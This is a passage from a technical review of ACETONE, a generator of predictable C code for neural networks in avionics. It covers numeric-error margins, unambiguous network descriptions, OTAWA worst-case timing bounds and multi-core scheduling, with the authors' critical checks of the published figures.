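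| SL1 | The number format and what happens outside its range | What is 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers, which end at 127? |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations and the approximations of functions such as the exponential | Which two of three numbers does the program add first? |
| SL3 | The use of registers, memory and special instructions, and the rounding rule | Does the processor round before or after adding? |

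At SL3, the program's outputs match the trained network's to the last bit, so no margin is needed. Reaching this level takes a lot of work because the program must re-implement the training framework's arithmetic exactly. A lower level is easier to reach, but the trained network must then stay within its limits by a margin large enough to cover the extra error.

#### The aircraft-loads network

Valot and colleagues tested ACETONE on a network that calculates the loads on an aircraft, for use in helicopter avionics. The network has three fully connected layers with ReLU activations, and the test set had 2,000 samples.

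Two metrics gave the tightest margin. One was R², the share of the variation in the true loads that the network accounts for. The requirement was at least 0.8 and the trained network reached 0.821, so the implementation could use up 0.021. The authors relate this budget *g* to the margin by

*g* = (ε² + 2ε|*b*|) / *V*

where *b* is the network's average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling out, and *V* is the variance of the true loads. This gives ε = 0.015. The other metric, the explained variance score, gave the same value.

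The formula is a safe bound only if the program's deviations are unrelated to the network's own errors. In the worst case, every deviation would increase the network's error. The mean absolute error, 0.033, would then have to replace |*b*|, which is only 0.0003, and the margin would shrink to about 0.003.

ACETONE's code stayed well within both margins. On an NXP T1042, its maximum error was 0.0000007, about 20,000 times smaller than 0.015. Code from onnx2c, another open-source generator, had the same maximum error. Valot and colleagues compiled both programs without optimisation. On an Intel server, they also ran the network in other number formats with a modified version of ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX models. The 16-bit floating-point version passed with an error of 0.002, while the 12-bit and 10-bit integer versions failed with errors of 0.03 and 0.1.

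The result is good evidence that ACETONE implements this small network correctly, although the tie with onnx2c suggests that any careful single-precision implementation would pass. The test is most useful for catching a wrong convention or a number format with too few digits. It does not cover convolutions or pooling, whose conventions differ most between frameworks. The weight estimator does not test ACETONE either, because it has recurrent layers, which ACETONE cannot handle. Its C code came from a model built by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software.

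### What the tests leave unproved

The inequality for the largest error holds for any input, but the engineers know the size of its terms only for the inputs they tested. If they test 2,000 inputs drawn independently and at random from those met in service, and none produces an error above the margin, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of inputs in service would. For 1,000 inputs, the figure is 0.3%. That is a weak guarantee for a system that makes a decision every second, and real test sets are rarely perfect random samples.

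The tests probably provide better evidence than these percentages suggest, because in a small network analysts can bound the small rounding error that each operation adds and follow its growth through the layers. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the margin to future work. They also propose adding a second number to the model description, an upper limit on the probability that the error exceeds the margin. Demonstrating this limit might require specially chosen test inputs.

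EASA's concept paper restricts this verification to the test set, which the authors think may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation. Data scientists choose test data to judge the network's predictions, so it may miss the inputs that cause the largest rounding errors. Engineers don't need to know the correct answers to compare the program with the training framework, so they can run both on as many new inputs as they like, including extreme ones.

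### Making the description itself unambiguous

All these checks assume that the network's description is clear. At a 2024 conference in Toulouse, Gauffriau and colleagues presented an extension of NNEF, the text format they preferred at the time. An NNEF file includes every setting explicitly, including the padding on each edge, and lists activation functions as separate instructions. But the NNEF specification does not formally define how a series of instructions runs. The order of the lines in the file is one correct order of execution, even when others would be equally valid.

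The file is translated into a Petri net, a standard notation for processes, to define the valid orders. Each variable is a place that can hold tokens, and a token means the variable is ready for use. An instruction can run once all its inputs have a token. It then removes one token from each input and puts new ones in its output place, one for every later instruction that needs the result. The net therefore allows exactly the valid orders.

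The extension also lets engineers divide a network between several parts of a chip. Software on a processor core has to follow DO-178C, while a circuit on a programmable chip follows the hardware standard DO-254, so each needs its own description. The researchers add instructions for exchanging data between the parts and show formally that the divided network behaves like the original. They tried this on Nvidia's Xavier platform with code for its graphics processor, which they believed could comply with DO-178C "with some effort".

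ONNX, the format that Valot and colleagues chose, has larger gaps. They consider it more or less adequate at SL0, although some of its operation definitions lack critical details. It does not meet SL1 because it does not define what happens when a result is outside the range of its number format. The SONNX working group is preparing a stricter version, or profile, of ONNX for safety-related uses, with more formal definitions of the operations. ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* links to this profile alongside the tools of the Toulouse research chair that develops ACETONE.

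Even with a stricter format, the conversion into it would still need to be checked. Valot and colleagues always had to modify the ONNX files exported from Keras because the code generators did not support some operations or settings. They point out that it is unclear whether the converted model is still equivalent to the original unless the conversion tool is qualified or has enough in-service experience, or both versions are reviewed.

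## Bounding the running time on one core and on several

The ACETONE team computes its timing bounds with OTAWA, an open-source toolbox for WCET analysis developed at IRIT. Ballabriga, Cassé and colleagues (2010) introduced the toolbox in *OTAWA*, and other researchers can extend it with their own analyses.

### How OTAWA computes a bound

OTAWA works on the compiled program, because running time depends on the machine instructions that the compiler chose. According to IRIT, it reads the executable and extracts its control flow graph. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor always executes from first to last, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. OTAWA then uses a model of the processor, including any caches, to work out the longest time each block can take.

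The engineer has to supply a file of flow facts, which restrict the paths the program can take. Most are loop limits. An analysis tool often cannot determine from machine code how many times a loop will repeat, and without a limit it cannot compute a bound on the running time.

OTAWA combines all this into an optimisation problem. If *t*ᵢ is the longest time for block *i* and *x*ᵢ is the number of times it runs, a solver looks for the largest possible value of

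*t*₁*x*₁ + *t*₂*x*₂ + … + *t*ₙ*x*ₙ

The counts must describe a possible path, so the program enters and leaves each block the same number of times, and no loop exceeds its limit. The result is an upper bound on the WCET and may be well above the true value.

In an example with invented block times, a neuron has 50 inputs. Setting up the sum takes 20 cycles, each pass through the loop takes 30, and ReLU takes 4 or 9 depending on the sign of the result. The solver uses the slower case for ReLU, so the bound is 20 + 50 × 30 + 9 = 1,529 cycles. The loop accounts for nearly all of the bound, so if an engineer gave a loop limit of 100 instead of 50, the bound would almost double but remain safe. A limit of 40 would make the bound unsafe, because the loop runs 50 times.

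Flow facts are easy to write for ACETONE's code because every loop runs over neurons, inputs or pixels, and the network's description fixes how many there are. The arrays are static, so an analyst also knows where the data will be in memory.

### The ACAS Xu bounds

In 2021, the team compiled the prototype to run without an operating system on a single-core ARM processor, chosen from those OTAWA could model. The analysis was instantaneous and gave bounds of 29.3 million cycles for the regular ACAS Xu network and 136.7 million for the decreasing one.

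The ETR paper describes the analysis as covering the 1,000 test samples, which is puzzling because a static bound should hold for any input. Each figure is presumably for a single run. If the figures were totals for 1,000 runs, each run of the regular network would take only about two cycles per weight, which is too few to load two numbers, multiply them and add the product to a sum.

The second bound is 4.7 times the first, although the decreasing network has only 2.1 times as many weights. The authors attribute differences between bounds to the number of layers and neurons, the activation function and the number format, but they do not discuss this ratio. When they timed both programs on an ordinary computer, the decreasing network took 2.2 times as long, close to the ratio of their weight counts, so the rest of the gap between the bounds probably comes from the analysis.

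One possible cause is that the prototype used the same loops for every layer. If the engineer gives each loop a single limit, that limit has to be large enough for the widest layer. OTAWA would then count every layer of the decreasing network as 128 neurons with 128 inputs each, although the last hidden layer has only 16 neurons. The total would be 6 × 128 × 128 = 98,304 multiplications instead of 27,856. For the regular network, the total would rise only from 13,000 to 7 × 50 × 50 = 17,500.

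This predicts a ratio of 5.6, which is too high but closer than 2.1. The other networks in the ETR paper allow a further test. If the explanation is right, networks with the same number format should have similar bounds per multiplication once the extra multiplications are counted.

| Network | Number format | Bound (million cycles) | Cycles per weight | Cycles per multiplication under widest-layer limits |
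|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, regular | Single precision | 29.3 | 2,258 | 1,677 |
| ACAS Xu, decreasing | Single precision | 136.7 | 4,907 | 1,390 |
| Sigmoid, layers of up to 128 neurons | Single precision | 269.6 | 12,353 | 1,829 |
| Same shape as ACAS Xu, decreasing | Integer | 90.7 | 3,258 | 923 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, 8 hidden layers of 64 | Double precision | 111.1 | 3,742 | 3,014 |
| ReLU, 16 hidden layers of 512 | Double precision | 109,073 | 26,005 | 24,475 |

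Widest-layer limits fit the three single-precision networks well, reducing the variation in their cycles per weight from a factor of 5.5 to 1.3. They do not fit the largest network, whose bound is 982 times that of the other double-precision network instead of the predicted 121. Its activation function takes less computation, which should have made the ratio smaller. Widest-layer limits are therefore a plausible inference for ACAS Xu, but something else must have inflated the bound for the largest network.

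Such an overestimate could make a fast enough processor appear too slow. At an illustrative clock rate of 100 MHz, 136.7 million cycles take 1.4 seconds, too long for a system that needs an advisory every second. At the same 1,390 cycles per multiplication, the 27,856 multiplications the network actually performs would take about 0.4 seconds. The current templates give each layer its own loops, so an engineer can state each loop's exact limit.

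### Keras2c and uTVM

The team could not obtain a bound for Keras2c because its code calls library functions for which they had no flow facts. Without these, OTAWA had no limit on how many times the loops in those functions could repeat.

Keras2c's larger programs ran about 18 to 25 times faster than ACETONE's on the ACAS Xu networks, although the ETR paper's abstract calls the two tools "equally efficient". For an aircraft, ACETONE's slower program may still be the better choice if its known bound is below the deadline.

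Despite the failed analysis, some C code generated from Keras models can be analysed statically. Analysts can bound the code that *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* describes for the Patmos processor. With enough work, someone could also write flow facts for the functions that Keras2c calls.

In 2022, De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues extended the comparison to uTVM with a static runtime. According to the project's description, as copied on Ecosyste.ms (*utvm_staticrt_codegen*), the static runtime replaces the usual runtime on the device with generated C code that executes the compiled model statically, which reduces code size and execution time. It is therefore more comparable to ACETONE than a runtime that interprets the network.

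The benchmarks were ACAS Xu, LeNet, the larger image classifier AlexNet and an audio network. The team computed worst-case execution time (WCET) bounds with OTAWA and measured execution times on a Cortex-A15. In their 2023 talk, De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues judged ACETONE "competitive with the state of the art" in semantics preservation, WCET, measured time and memory layout. The stated scope of their Docker image does not include the WCET analysis.

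### Dividing a network between cores

A single core may be too slow for larger networks, even with the faster convolutions. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say that aeronautics is moving to multi-core processors but is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. They therefore extended ACETONE in 2026 to split one network across several ordinary cores.

The multi-core method treats each layer as a task in a graph, where an edge from one layer to another means that the second needs the first one's output. Each task has a worst-case execution time (WCET), and each edge has a delay that applies only if the two layers run on different cores. The cores must be identical and have equally fast access to the shared memory, so a layer has the same WCET on every core.

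The method schedules whole layers, so the C code for each layer is the same as in the single-core version, and the evidence that it is traceable and predictable still holds. But the method can only run layers in parallel if the network already has branches. LeNet-5 and the ACAS Xu networks are simple chains, and ACETONE does not add branches itself. To run these networks in parallel, an engineer must first split some layers into separate branches, as Gauffriau and colleagues did for LeNet-5.

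#### Finding a schedule

A schedule assigns each task a core and a start time. ACETONE fixes the schedule before generating the code, and each task runs without interruption once it starts. The aim is to finish the last task as early as possible. This problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time needed to find the best schedule can grow very quickly with the number of tasks.

Sometimes two cores should both run the same task. In one example, task 1 takes one unit of time on the first core, and sending its result to the second core takes another. Task 5 needs that result, so it can't start on the second core until time 2. If the second core runs its own copy of task 1, task 5 can start at time 1.

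An exact method and two heuristics were tried. The exact method expresses the rules of a valid schedule as constraints and uses IBM's CP Optimizer to solve them. An earlier formulation by other researchers had a variable for every possible transfer from a task on one core to a task on another. With 50 tasks and four cores, a full table of these variables has 50 × 50 × 4 × 4 = 40,000 entries. The new formulation replaces them with a requirement that a task wait for its input, either from a copy of the earlier task on the same core or from the earliest copy on another core, plus the transfer delay. It also limits the number of copies of a task to the number of tasks that use its result.

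Both heuristics prioritize tasks with the longest chain of work still to follow and place each on the core where it can start soonest. The insertion scheduling heuristic (ISH) then tries to fill any gap with a shorter task that is ready to run. The duplication scheduling heuristic (DSH) first tries to shorten the gap by copying earlier tasks, as in the example above.

The tests compared the methods on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 tasks, with 2 to 20 cores. ISH was fastest. DSH gave schedules at least as good, but needed up to nearly two minutes per graph and more memory for the copies. The exact method was best with few cores, which matters because safety-critical systems rarely use more than four. It was also by far the slowest. For 50 tasks, it averaged at least 54 minutes and often reached the one-hour limit.

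An hour is acceptable for a calculation that engineers do once, before compiling. But the paper also calls its formulation efficient for several hundred tasks. Its tests do not support this, since the solver found no usable schedules within the hour for graphs of more than 50 tasks. The paper suggests starting the solver from a DSH schedule to save time.

#### Flags and shared buffers

ACETONE generates a separate inference function for each core and inserts writing and reading operators where data must pass between cores. Each ordered pair of cores has one array in shared memory for the data and one counter, called a flag.

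For the first transfer, the sender waits until the flag is 0, copies the data into the array and raises the flag to 1. The receiver waits for the 1, copies the data into its own memory and raises the flag to 2 to show that the array is free. For the next transfer, the sender waits for the 2 and raises the flag to 3. This prevents the sender from overwriting data before the receiver has copied it, and the receiver from reading old data.

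For *m* cores, this takes *m*(*m* − 1) flags and the same number of arrays, or 24 variables in total for four cores and 760 for twenty. Because each pair has only one array, a sender may have to wait for the receiver to collect an earlier message before continuing.

Waiting also complicates the timing analysis, because a loop that waits for another core has no fixed number of repetitions. An engineer cannot give OTAWA a limit by looking at that core's program alone. The analysis uses OTAWA only to bound the copying. It then adds up the bounds on each core and, wherever cores must wait for each other, continues from the latest of their finishing times.

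### A GoogleNet-style network on four cores

The test network for the extension is based on GoogleNet. It begins with two large convolutions in sequence, each followed by pooling, and then has two inception modules, each with four parallel branches. DSH produced a schedule in which each of the four cores runs the opening layers itself, so that none has to wait for data from the others.

| | Bound, one core | Bound, four cores | Measured, one core | Measured, four cores |
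|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (billion cycles) | 29.0 | 26.8 | 2.42 | 2.22 |
| Parallel part (billion cycles) | 4.81 | 2.60 | 0.272 | 0.186 |

The bound for the whole network fell by 8%, and the bound for the parallel part, which includes the second pooling layer and both modules, fell by 46%. The overall reduction is smaller because the two opening convolutions run one after the other and, with bounds of 8.16 and 15.9 billion cycles, make up 83% of the single-core total. Even if the parallel part took no time, the total would fall by only 17%.

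A better schedule or more cores would help little, because the slowest branch in each module consists of two convolutions that must run in sequence. These four layers account for 2.56 of the parallel part's 2.60 billion cycles. A larger gain would require splitting individual convolutions across cores. If four cores shared the two opening convolutions equally and communication took no time, the bound for the whole network would drop to about 8.8 billion cycles, 70% below the single-core bound.

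Aït-Aïssa and colleagues report that measured time on the four Cortex-A15 cores of a Keystone II chip fell by 8% overall, matching the bound, and by 31% in the parallel part. The overall figure does not agree with their layer times. Parallel execution saved 86 million cycles, less than 4% of the one-core total of 2.42 billion, and the other layers took about as long as before. The published layer times add up to about 2.34 billion cycles on four cores, not the reported 2.22 billion, so the overall reduction was probably between 3% and 4%.

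The paper attributes the smaller gain in the parallel part, 31% against 46%, to the time senders spend waiting for an array to become free. The layer times suggest a simpler cause, which is that the slowest branches account for a larger share of the parallel part's single-core time on the Cortex-A15 (65%) than in the bound (53%). With the Cortex-A15 times, even a schedule with no waiting would save only 34%, so waiting can explain only a small part of the difference.

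### Why the bounds do not yet apply to the test board

OTAWA has no model of the Keystone II's processor, so the bounds are for code compiled for the lpc2138, a simpler ARM-based chip that OTAWA supports. They are meant only for estimating the relative gain from parallel execution, not for comparison with the measured times.

Multiplying the lpc2138 bounds by a constant would not solve the problem, because their ratio to the single-core times measured on the Cortex-A15 varies between layers. The ratio is 11 for the second opening convolution and 34 for the first convolution in the slowest branch of the second module. An applicant who wanted to fly this network on the Keystone II would need a timing model of that chip. The team's formulas for cache misses in matrix multiplication could supply part of it.

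With several cores, an analyst also has to account for interference, the delay when cores compete for the shared memory. A layer's WCET then depends on what the other cores are doing at the same time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues treat a detailed study of interference as outside their scope and assume that a margin added to every WCET covers it. They do not give the size of the margin or show how to calculate one that is certain to be large enough.

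In their measurements, the layer that reads the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores ran it at once. That matters little because the layer is short, but the second convolution in the first module's slowest branch also took 21% longer, which directly delays the final result. Each figure is the highest from about ten runs, so the worst case could be higher.
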